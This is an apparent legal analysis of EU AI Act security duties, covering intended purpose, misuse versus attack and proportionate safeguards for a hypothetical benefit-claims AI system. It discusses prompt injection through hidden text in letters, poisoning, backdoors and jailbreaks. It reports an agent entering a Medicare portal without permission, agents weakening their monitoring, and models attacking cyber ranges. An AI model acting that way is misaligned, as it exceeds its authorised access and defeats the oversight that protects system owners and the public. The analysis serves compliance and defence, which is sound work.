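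The border agency could use the model in an automated gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport chip. That is verification too, so it doesn't count as remote identification. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it is doing remote identification. The draft also treats live face recognition that identifies people at a crossing point as high-risk under the separate heading of border control. The Commission adds that neither the place of deployment nor the type of sensor is decisive under that heading. The same gate camera can therefore serve a high-risk purpose or a less regulated one.

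An attacker who has stolen a phone or a passport wants the model to find a false match, while an attacker on a wanted list wants it to miss a real one. If the company raises the similarity threshold for a match, impostors are less likely to succeed, but people on the wanted list are more likely to go undetected.

The assets differ just as much. A phone holds one person's biometric template, while the criminal database holds many people's. An insider who can edit the database could delete a name from it. A false match on the phone exposes one person's messages, whereas a false match against the database could get an innocent traveller detained. A security test of the model that ignores its intended purpose would not show which kind of error matters more.

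### Terms that exclude what the marketing invites

A provider might try to limit its duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. For example, the company could sell its document reader to public authorities under terms that forbid using it in benefit decisions, while its brochure describes how a town used it to catch two hundred false claims.

The European Commission rejects this in its draft. An exclusion in the terms isn't enough if the provider's presentation, examples or product positioning effectively promotes the excluded use. Providers should describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently across all their materials. On this reading, the brochure overrides the exclusion in the terms, and the document reader is high-risk. The company would then have to secure it against dishonest claimants, whom it might have left out of its threat list because of the exclusion.

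Less blatant cases will be harder to judge. For example, a salesperson may email one customer that the tool works well on benefit claims, contradicting every published document. The email looks like a "statement" under Article 3(12), but the Commission's test concerns the overall presentation, which a single email may not change.

### Systems without a narrow purpose

A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot is sold for drafting letters, analysing documents and any other task a customer chooses. An official could already paste a benefit claim into one.

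Under the Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user decides what to do with such a tool, and therefore defines its intended purpose and may take on a provider's obligations. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended "by the provider". The argument is stronger where the provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses and a customer uses the system for one anyway. Article 25 of the Act does cover general-purpose systems that become high-risk only when somebody changes their purpose, so the legislators clearly expected some of these systems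 not to be high-risk at first. The main disagreement is about providers that have excluded no high-risk uses, and in that case the text better supports the Commission's reading.

It would also make intended purpose a poor guide to security. Annex III covers eight areas, from education to border control, and each has its own attackers and victims. A provider that excluded none of these areas would owe protection appropriate to exam grading, asylum applications and benefit claims. The provider could secure the assistant for the most dangerous use it can think of, or exclude high-risk uses everywhere. Excluding them is far cheaper and will probably be the common choice.

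The European Commission would treat several linked AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The same would apply to *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, when they work together. The claims company therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting its product into a reader, a comparer and a flagger. Treating these parts as one system also makes sense for security, because an instruction hidden in a letter enters through the reader and does its damage in the flagger.

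If an authority tells an agent to clear a backlog of claims, what an attacker could achieve depends much less on that purpose than on whether the agent can read email, change a claimant's bank details or release a payment. These permissions are part of the operational context. A provider securing an agent would do better to start with the list of permissions than with the statement of purpose.

### When a deployer changes the purpose

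Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the authority has bought only the tool that suggests which official should handle a claim. Staff notice that the tool is less confident about unusual claims, and the authority adopts a policy of treating low confidence as a sign of fraud. The authority is now using the tool to flag benefit claims for possible fraud, which makes it the tool's provider. It must therefore meet all the requirements of Article 15, including protection against poisoning, for a model that it didn't train and may be unable to inspect.

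Article 25(2) requires the original provider to give the new provider the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless the original provider had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Much the same statement keeps a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category. An authority that builds a claims checker on an assistant with such an exclusion could therefore bear the whole security duty without any right under Article 25(2) to help from the company that made the assistant.

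The rule on changed purposes covers only systems that were not high-risk before. The claims system is already high-risk, so the rule would not apply if the authority used the system to choose people for criminal investigation. But the Act's definition of a substantial modification includes a change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, so the authority would probably become the provider anyway.

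Article 25 has no test for how much a system's use must change before misuse becomes a new purpose, yet the difference determines who is responsible for the security work. One official's private habit of distrusting low-confidence claims looks like misuse, which the original provider must consider if it is reasonably foreseeable, while a written policy to distrust them looks like a new purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, lists guidelines on value-chain responsibilities and on substantial modification among those the Commission's AI Office is preparing.

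### Whether providers set their own burden

One objection is that the provider decides how much security it must provide, because the required security depends on the intended purpose and the provider writes that purpose. The claims company could state that its system is only for documents that officials have already verified as genuine. That condition would nominally remove most of the risk from forged letters and doctored bank statements.

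The rule on sales materials partly answers the objection. The company would have to repeat its condition in every brochure, and customers would ask why they should buy a system that checks claims only after somebody has checked the documents. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators who enforce the Act, also supervise the provider's assessment of the system's purpose.

The AI Act also requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an official uploading an unverified letter. The same idea appears elsewhere in EU product law. In the draft of EN 40000-1-2, CEN-CENELEC refers manufacturers to section 2.8 of the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on product rules. Under that section, manufacturers should look beyond the use they intend and put themselves in the position of an average user.

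A limit is also more convincing when the provider builds it into the product. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system on a vessel used by border authorities can detect people in the water, but it falls outside the border-control category because it is "intended and technically limited" to avoiding collisions. The claims company could similarly make its system reject any document without an official's electronic stamp.

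These replies work well against a provider that misdescribes what its system is for, but less well against one that describes the purpose accurately and assumes optimistic conditions of use. The company might assume that the authority will keep the system on a closed network, train every official and clear its backlog within a week. Each condition is reasonable, appears in every document and lowers the estimated risk, but the authority may not be able to meet all of them. Article 26 requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, so the authority should check before buying the system whether it can do so.

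## Foreseeable misuse and deliberate attack

An authority that can't meet the provider's conditions of use may well run the system anyway. For instance, untrained temporary workers will use it, and one may log in with a colleague's password. Providers have to consider such behaviour as reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Article 3(13) defines foreseeable misuse as use of a system "in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management, repeats the definition almost word for word, but CEN-CENELEC has added two notes. One extends foreseeable behaviour to "all types of relevant users", so the claims company has to consider the temporary worker as well as the trained official. According to the other, misuse "can be intentional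 or unintentional", which covers both an official who misreads a score and one who knowingly uses the system to treat a claimant unfairly.

Article 15(5) describes attacks in its own terms, even though an attack could be seen as a severe form of intentional misuse. It refers to "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter what a system does, and it doesn't mention misuse or foreseeability.

### What depends on the label

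A provider handles misuse through the general risk process in Article 9, which covers only harm to people. If a forged bank statement counted only as misuse, the provider could ignore the money the authority lost, which it can't do under Article 15(5).

Foreseeable misuse and deliberate attack also call for different safeguards. The European Commission's *Recital 65* page says misuse covers what providers can expect from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the particular system's characteristics and use. The provider should describe risky circumstances, including those of foreseeable misuse, in the instructions for use so that the deployer can take them into account. Such a warning may well work on a careless official, but it won't stop a fraud ring, and a very detailed warning could reveal the system's weaknesses to the ring.

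Under the same recital, measures against foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training" for the system, although providers are encouraged to consider it. The phrase reads more naturally as training of the model than as courses for staff. If hidden instructions in a medical letter were only misuse, the company could argue that it need not retrain its model to ignore them. But the recital covers only misuse, so the company can't make that argument under Article 15(5), where retraining may be one of the appropriate solutions.

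Attacks and misuse can overlap, but either can occur without the other. A thief who copies the archive of past cases, or a stranger who plants a backdoor in a model before the company downloads it, commits an attack but not misuse, because neither uses the AI system. An official who makes a private habit of treating low confidence as a sign of fraud misuses the system without attacking it. Nothing in the Act makes the two categories exclusive, so a provider who finds an act that fits both should assume that both sets of duties apply.

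Misuse can also make an attack easier. Officials who share a password in the busy season mean no harm, but they give a thief more chances to steal it and make it harder to work out afterwards who logged in.

### Accidents and attacks in Article 15

The Act also distinguishes attacks from accidents. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) base this distinction on intent. They read Article 15(4), on robustness, as covering unintentional errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, as covering deliberate interference. Both paragraphs are meant to make the system perform consistently.

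The history of the text supports this reading. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety" and did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's first draft of the Act moved resilience to attack under cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers still call resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness", so an engineer's robustness report may contain much of the evidence a lawyer needs for the cybersecurity file.

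The division fits less well with the Cybersecurity Act (Regulation (EU) 2019/881), which is the basis for EU security certificates and also counts unintentional events as cyber threats. Yet under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can show that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues object that the AI Act "artificially splits" the Cybersecurity Act's concept of cybersecurity.

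They also argue that the Act sets a stricter standard for accidents than for attacks, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attackers. They explain that providers have more control over faults in their own systems than over strangers, which justifies a slightly lower standard for attacks. The point about control is sensible, but the wording is weak evidence that the Act sets a lower standard. "Resilient" without a qualifier could just as easily be the stricter requirement, because "as resilient as possible" doesn't require providers to do what nobody can achieve.

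A provider can't always tell an accident from an attack. Suppose a hospital's letter template contains a leftover line telling the hospital's own AI tool to treat the patient's details as confirmed. The claims system reads the letter and follows the instruction. This is an accidental fault arising from contact with another system, so Article 15(4) applies. If a claimant had added the same line on purpose, Article 15(5) would apply. The input is identical in both cases, so one safeguard has to satisfy both paragraphs. In practice, the stricter of the two requirements would therefore govern any attack that could also happen by accident.

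Another mismatch is that Article 15(4) calls for technical and organisational measures, while Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. But much of the claims system's protection is organisational, such as having a second official approve large payments. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must take such measures for cybersecurity, but they point out that deployers must take both kinds to follow the instructions for use. The company's surest way to make the second official's approval part of the system's protection is therefore to write it into those instructions.

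### Who counts as an unauthorised third party

The Act doesn't define "unauthorised third parties". Recital 76, which accompanies the article, uses "malicious third parties" instead. The two phrases can cover different people, because malice depends on motive rather than permission.

Article 15(5) covers a claimant who hides an instruction in a medical letter, even though the authority asks claimants to upload letters. The authority has permitted the claimant to send evidence, but not to change how the system judges it. "Unauthorised" has to refer to altering what the system does, rather than to using the upload page, because the article lists inputs designed to make a model err among the attacks it covers, and people who are allowed to submit inputs can carry out such attacks.

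It is less certain that this is also misuse. The authority uses the system, while the claimant only supplies documents to it, so the claimant may not be a "relevant user". It is therefore safer to call this an attack than to call it misuse.

A legitimate user can also persuade a model to break its rules, which is known as a *jailbreak*. Suppose the company adds a chat window where officials can ask about a file, and forbids the model to discuss anyone else's claim. A curious official persuades it to discuss a neighbour's claim. This is intentional misuse, because the official is a user who deliberately departs from the intended purpose. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity because jailbreaks exploit weaknesses in a model to get round its safety constraints.

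The Act's rules for *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, roughly the most capable general models, support the same conclusion. Recital 115 lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the things that cybersecurity protection for those models should address. The recital doesn't govern the claims system directly, but it would be odd if circumvention were a security matter for the underlying model and not for the high-risk system built on it.

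Intent remains an awkward criterion even here. Another official might ask a series of innocent questions about a shared address, and the model might reveal the neighbour's claim in its answers. The neighbour would suffer the same loss of privacy as in a deliberate attack. The company should test with both innocent and cunning questions, because cunning questions alone would miss accidental disclosures.

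The term "third parties" in the first sentence of Article 15(5) does not clearly cover insiders. An official who queries the scores to copy the model works for the deployer, while an engineer who plants a backdoor works for the provider. The provider is the company that has to comply, so the engineer is arguably not a third party, and a strict reading might exclude them.

The company couldn't safely drop insiders from its threat list just because one sentence mentions third parties. The article's list of AI-specific attacks includes data and model poisoning without specifying who does it, and Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity without mentioning third parties. CEN-CENELEC's note on intentional misuse also covers the official in the general risk process.

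### A break-in without a malicious person

In June 2026, while researching public healthcare costs, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government disclosed the case on 24 September. No malicious person appears to have been behind the break-in.

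OpenAI and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disagree about part of what happened, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). OpenAI says its model accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining at the time. Both say there is no evidence that the model reached personal records.

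The government heard about the access late. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June and OpenAI's email to the responsible agency to 10 September. OpenAI says it discovered the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work, so the company running the agent apparently did not know about the break-in for about two months.

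The portal wasn't a high-risk AI system under EU law, but something similar could happen to one. Suppose a journalist who only wants to know how often the authority rejects disability claims asks an agent to find out, and the agent gets into the archive of past cases. If Article 15(5) covers only deliberate interference, it is hard to say whose intention would bring this case under it, unless the agent's pursuit of its task is enough. "Unauthorised" fits this case much better than "malicious", since nobody had given the agent permission to enter the archive.

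Article 15(4) could also apply, because it covers errors and faults that arise from a system's interaction with "other systems". The definition of foreseeable misuse could too, as it explicitly includes interaction with other AI systems. It is not clear that either was written with break-ins in mind, but together they make it hard to argue that nobody is responsible for a break-in by an agent.

The archive needs the same protection against a thief and against the journalist's agent. But a threat list based only on who would profit from an attack will leave out an agent with nothing to gain. The company also needs to ask which automated visitors can reach the system and what they might do to finish a task.

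Attacks by AI agents from outside an organisation are now foreseeable. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means. In September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. An organisation's own agents can also pose a danger. In October, OpenAI described cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

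### Which attackers a provider should foresee

Article 15(5) does not expressly limit the duty to foreseeable attackers. The Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230), which sets safety requirements for machines, by contrast refers to reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. Under that wording, the maker of an industrial robot can't ignore an attack just because it is malicious, but need not plan for one that nobody could have expected.

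The AI Act probably leads to a similar result in a different way. Nolte and colleagues interpret the "relevant circumstances" in Article 15(5) as known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect cybersecurity, drawing on Article 13, which covers the instructions for use. They add that nobody can anticipate every type of attack. On this reading, the company is responsible for the attacks it should have expected.

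Two sets of results from AISI suggest that it is becoming unsafe to dismiss the risk of a lone claimant breaking into the authority's network to delete a flag. At the start of 2026, the company might have expected a claimant to doctor a bank statement and a criminal group to break into the network. A break-in by a lone claimant would have seemed far-fetched, because few people had the skills and those who did had better targets.

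AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The table compares the April results in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* with the December results in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The December times, costs and details of the defences come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Tokens are the fragments of text that models process.

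| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | Small and weakly defended | Small but hardened, with no deliberately planted route in |
| Successful models | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Success | 3 of 10 attempts | Every completed run |
| Budget or cost | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Median of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra |
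| Median time | Not given | 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Defence during the attack | No active defenders or defensive tools | Automated protection, but no human or AI response |

In April, AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of the simulated attack. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model completed 16. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

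The December network was an attempt to answer that question. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. The models received a goal and no further help, and AISI observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs for the newest model. (The five hours in the headline presumably refer to one of the quicker runs, since the median was about three times as long.)

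Several conditions made the December test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could get the models to do. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A network configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

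The network also differed from those of most organisations. It ran entirely on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely partly on cloud services, and it had no real users or ageing equipment. Real networks could be easier to attack in some ways, since users make mistakes and old equipment often has known weaknesses. AISI also expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The models might therefore be capable of more than the test showed.

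### Cheaper attacks and the claims system

A false disability claim could bring in more than $168 in its first month. If the December costs carried over to real networks, cost would no longer be a reason to leave a lone claimant off the threat list. The claimant would still need a capable model without effective safeguards and some way to reach the network. AISI did not measure how much these models help a human attacker, so its figures don't show how much skill the claimant would still need.

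Safeguards hinder attackers, but there are ways around them. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to the spread of attack software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API lets software use a model.) Providers shouldn't assume that attackers will use the public version of a model with its protections intact.

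Evidence of real attacks has only recently begun to match the tests. In late September, Martin reported record numbers of software fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts still had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. This is one agency's observation without a published count, but a provider would now find it hard to call such attackers unforeseeable.

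All this evidence concerns ordinary computer networks, and AISI did not test whether the models could poison training data or fool another model. Nolte and colleagues suggest treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if replacing the AI model with a non-AI one, such as a set of fixed rules, would remove it. Fixed rules would not follow an instruction hidden in a letter, so that weakness is specific to AI. A thief could break into the archive of past cases whether a model or fixed rules read the claims, so that weakness is conventional and falls outside prEN 18282.

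Conventional break-ins still matter for AI-specific risks because the training data, the model's parameters and its hidden instructions are all stored on ordinary computers. An attacker who gets into the network may be able to change the past cases directly, without filing hundreds of honest claims to influence the next version. The company might have rated poisoning as slow and expensive because it assumed that attackers had to use the upload page. Cheaper break-ins weaken that assumption, even if poisoning itself is no easier than before.

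Some attacks were already easy without AI. A claimant can type an instruction into the free-text box, and the company should have foreseen that from the start. AI makes more difference to attacks that used to take a patient expert, such as working out which small changes to a document alter its score. The December models' ability to plan and run experiments might carry over to that work. A provider could find out by letting such a model attack the provider's system during testing, which would be better evidence than a result from a simulated company network.

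The NCSC concludes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". For a provider under the AI Act, this means dating its threat list. Recital 65 calls for a continuous risk process with regular reviews but sets no interval. If the claims company reviewed its list only at the yearly retraining, in March 2026, the list would still describe the lone claimant as harmless to the network when AISI published its December results.

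## How much protection is proportionate

The claims company's threat list includes lone claimants and AI agents. Some safeguards would make their attacks harder but would probably cost more than the system saves. For example, officials could retype every letter by hand so that no hidden text reached the model, or the company could retrain the model every month using only cases that two people had checked.

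The AI Act requires "appropriate" measures, and Recital 64 suggests what that means. Providers' measures should take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art and be "proportionate and effective to meet the objectives" of the Act. On the usual reading, a measure is effective if it lowers the risk, and proportionate if that reduction justifies the burden.

A measure can pass one test and fail the other. A filter that deletes white text from uploaded letters costs almost nothing, but a claimant can get past it with pale grey text. Retyping every letter would work much better, but the authority would need many typists, and it bought the system to save staff time.

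### What Article 9(5) requires

The binding rule is in Article 9, on risk management. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as amended in 2026. Under paragraph 5, the provider's measures must be such that "the relevant residual risk associated with each hazard", and the system's overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

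The paragraph also sets out how to choose the measures. The provider first eliminates or reduces identified risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". For risks that cannot be eliminated, it adds adequate mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It then gives deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

A provider therefore has to do everything technically feasible to reduce the risk, and the risk that remains must be acceptable. Suppose a provider takes every feasible measure against hidden instructions, but the model still follows them in one of every five doctored letters. The remaining risk may be unacceptable, and if it is, the provider can't sell the system in that form.

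The opposite case, in which the remaining risk is already acceptable but an expensive redesign could lower it a little further, is harder. A literal reading of "in as far as technically feasible" requires the redesign. The main dispute about this paragraph is whether the company may forgo the redesign because of its cost.

The overall risk needs its own check because small risks add up. If ten kinds of attack each have a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.6%. The company might accept each risk on its own and still find the total too high.

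### The case for "as low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law requires whoever creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) quotes the classic test from the 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The court weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The mine or factory owner escapes liability only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, and must make this comparison before an accident happens.

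Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act's rules for high-risk systems work the same way. Providers must go on reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. The Act tolerates some risk, because Article 9(5) requires residual risk to be acceptable and does not require it to be zero.
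2. Providers' measures have to be proportionate, according to Recital 64, and Article 9(4) calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing them.
3. A measure is proportionate only if the risk it removes justifies its burden, including its cost.
4. The Act gives priority to safety and rights, so a burden slightly larger than the benefit is no excuse. The disproportion has to be gross.

The first premise is sound. The second is weaker than it looks, because recitals aren't binding and the balance in Article 9(4) is mainly between the Act's own requirements. For example, showing officials the reasons for each score makes the system more transparent, but it also shows a dishonest official how to help a friend avoid a flag. The provider has to balance those two effects even when cost isn't a factor.

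The third premise has some support from outside the Act, since proportionality is a general principle of EU law. But Recital 64 links proportionality to the Act's objectives and doesn't mention the provider's budget.

The fourth premise has the least support. Article 9 does not contain the words "reasonably practicable" or "gross disproportion". For the claim about gross disproportion, Teichmann cites a paper on the acceptability of investment risk, which can help explain what ALARP means but isn't evidence that EU legislators adopted it. Teichmann's references to Article 9(5) match the final Act, but the reference to the transparency duties uses Article 52, their number in the original proposal, instead of Article 50.

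Article 9(3) better supports the ALARP reading. It limits the whole article to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's design or development, or by providing adequate technical information. If only a fifty-million-euro redesign could remove a minor risk, the company could argue that the risk can't reasonably be mitigated. But the risk would then fall outside Article 9 altogether, and the company wouldn't even have to judge whether it was acceptable. The argument is therefore more convincing for remote risks than for serious ones that are expensive to fix.

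### Laws that mention cost

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on the security of personal data, lists "the costs of implementation" among the factors to consider when choosing security measures. Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive, on the cybersecurity of organisations in important sectors, also includes the cost of implementation. Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act do not mention cost.

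A lawyer could infer that the omission was deliberate, since the legislators had two models to copy and used neither. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because "appropriate" is flexible enough that a court could decide it already covers cost.

The difference could affect the claims system. Its archive of past cases holds health records, so the GDPR also applies to it. Suppose the authority decides, under the GDPR, that an extra layer of protection for the archive costs too much for the privacy it would add. The company can't simply copy that reasoning into its AI Act file, because the same layer might also stop an attacker from changing the training data, and the AI Act doesn't expressly allow the company to consider cost.

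### How "technically feasible" got into the Act

The wording of Article 9(5) came out of a disagreement between the EU institutions. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compared the drafts during the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase from the EU rules on medical devices. Under the definition in those rules, manufacturers need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The proposal left this definition out.

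In 2010 the European Commission objected to a medical-device standard that treated "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The standards body then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs but to record the analysis in a separate document.

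Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that a rule this strict encourages companies to hide how they decide. They preferred the Parliament's draft, which required risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and reduced "as far as technically feasible". They also recommended ALARP as a possible compromise, because safety specialists already understand it and it favours precaution.

The final Act keeps the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but not its "reasonably judged". The limit to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate comes from the Council's draft. Both sides of the argument about cost can therefore cite a phrase that supports them.

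### The workplace safety case

Fraser and Bello y Villarino saw an advantage in "technically feasible" because the Commission had no record of reading it literally. But the phrase had already appeared in an EU dispute about cost, the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (Case C-127/05, 2007).

Under a 1989 directive, employers must keep their staff safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work". British law required this only "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the European Commission argued that the qualification broke EU law. The United Kingdom replied that the exception was narrow, because an employer had to show that the sacrifice needed to avert a risk was grossly disproportionate to it and that the risk was insignificant by comparison.

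In a non-binding opinion to the Court, Advocate General Mengozzi thought that the Commission's case should fail, but he also rejected the British test. McDonald reports that Mengozzi thought the right question was whether it is "technically feasible to eliminate or reduce a risk". In his view, weighing costs against workers' health was not permissible, even if it would rarely favour employers.

The European Court of Justice dismissed the case without deciding whether the directive allows costs to be weighed. It held that the directive does not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what more the duty required.

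If a court gave "technically feasible" in the AI Act the meaning Mengozzi used, expense would not be an excuse under the first step of Article 9(5). That is possible but far from certain, because his opinion concerned a different law. That law's preamble states that safety should not be "subordinated to purely economic considerations", whereas Recital 64 of the AI Act calls for proportionate measures. Even the Commission accepted in that case that employers need not remove all risk, and that some risks are too small to need any measures.

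Critics also objected on practical grounds that the British test sounds strict but can leave an obvious hazard in place. *“Reasonably practicable” clause flouts the framework directive*, an article from the trade union research institute ETUI-REHS, describes a 1953 case in which a worker slipped on a factory floor covered in a film of oil. The employer was not at fault for keeping the factory open, because closing it would have cost too much compared with the risk of a fall. The answer would have been different for a risk of fire.

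Cost is probably a relevant factor under the AI Act, but a provider would be unwise to rely on it alone. The provider's file would be stronger if it showed that the remaining risk was acceptable and that the rejected measure would have achieved little for its cost. Stating that the provider couldn't afford the measure would help much less.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The provider first decides how much risk is acceptable, although an authority may later disagree. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228 requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify acceptable levels of risk. It makes management responsible for the policy for setting these criteria, so the decision shouldn't be left to the engineer who runs the tests.

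An objective criterion for the claims system might be that manipulated documents cause at most one wrongful refusal in 10,000 claims. Anyone with the data can check whether the system meets that limit, but they can't check a statement that the risk is "low". A limit of one in 100 would be just as objective, so requiring an objective criterion makes the threshold easier to check but not stricter.

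The company must also set its thresholds before it runs the tests, because Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

The draft of EN 40000-1-2, for products under the Cyber Resilience Act, also lets the manufacturer set the criteria. CEN-CENELEC says in the draft that manufacturers should take into account the state of the art, applicable standards, and the product's intended and foreseeable use, which limits their choice somewhat. For example, if competing products block a well-known attack, a manufacturer will struggle to justify a threshold that allows it.

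Leaving the level open makes sense because no single figure would suit exam grading, border control and disability benefits. But the provider pays for the controls, which gives it a reason to choose a lenient threshold. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, for fear of falling behind OpenAI. They also doubt that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, and quote the Commission's view that such judgements are "an eminently political responsibility".

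The Parliament's draft would have involved experts and outside stakeholders in the process where relevant. Article 9(5) as adopted does not mention them, but the company can still consult them. A disability organisation could say how many weeks its members can manage without a payment, which the company's engineers would otherwise have to guess.

### Small providers

Article 17(2) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers scale their quality management systems to the size of their organisation, but they must still maintain the rigour and level of protection needed to comply with the Act.

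A company's size affects how it organises its security work more than how secure its system has to be. In a small firm, one person might keep the threat list, and the director might approve the risk criteria at an ordinary meeting. A large firm might need a department and a committee. If the system assesses claims, a poisoned model is as dangerous to claimants in a small firm as in a large one, so the small firm can't use its size to justify weaker protection.

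NIS2 differs from the AI Act on this point, because an organisation's size is one factor in deciding which measures are proportionate. The British workplace safety test is closer to the AI Act. The United Kingdom told the European Court of Justice that its courts ignored an employer's financial position when they weighed a risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended the special focus of the AI Act's innovation measures to small mid-caps, companies somewhat larger than small and medium-sized ones. Help with innovation may make compliance easier for them, but it doesn't lower the security standard.

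### A rule for weighing cost

A simple formula makes the ALARP idea more precise. The provider adopts a control unless

C > k × Δp × L

where:

- *C* is the yearly cost of the control, including staff time, delays and any loss of usefulness;
- *Δp* (delta p) is the amount by which the control lowers the probability that an attack succeeds in a given year;
- *L* is the total loss if the attack succeeds;
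- *k* is the disproportion factor, which sets how far the cost may exceed the benefit before the provider can refuse.

Δp × L is the average loss that the control prevents each year. At k = 1, the provider can refuse any control that costs more than it saves. A higher k gives extra weight to safety, as in the British test, where the provider can refuse a control only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Mengozzi's test amounts to an infinite k, because no cost is high enough to excuse the provider.

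The AI Act contains no such formula and no value for k. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that some specialists increase the permitted disproportion as the risk grows. They think this suits AI, which has many risks that are unlikely but very serious.

Suppose a fraud ring could poison the claims model and cause a loss of €2 million. The company can test every new version for signs of poisoning, and officials can check a sample of unflagged claims by hand. Together these checks cost €150,000 a year and cut the annual probability of a successful attack from 5% to 1%. All these figures are invented. The table also shows the results if both probabilities are ten times lower.

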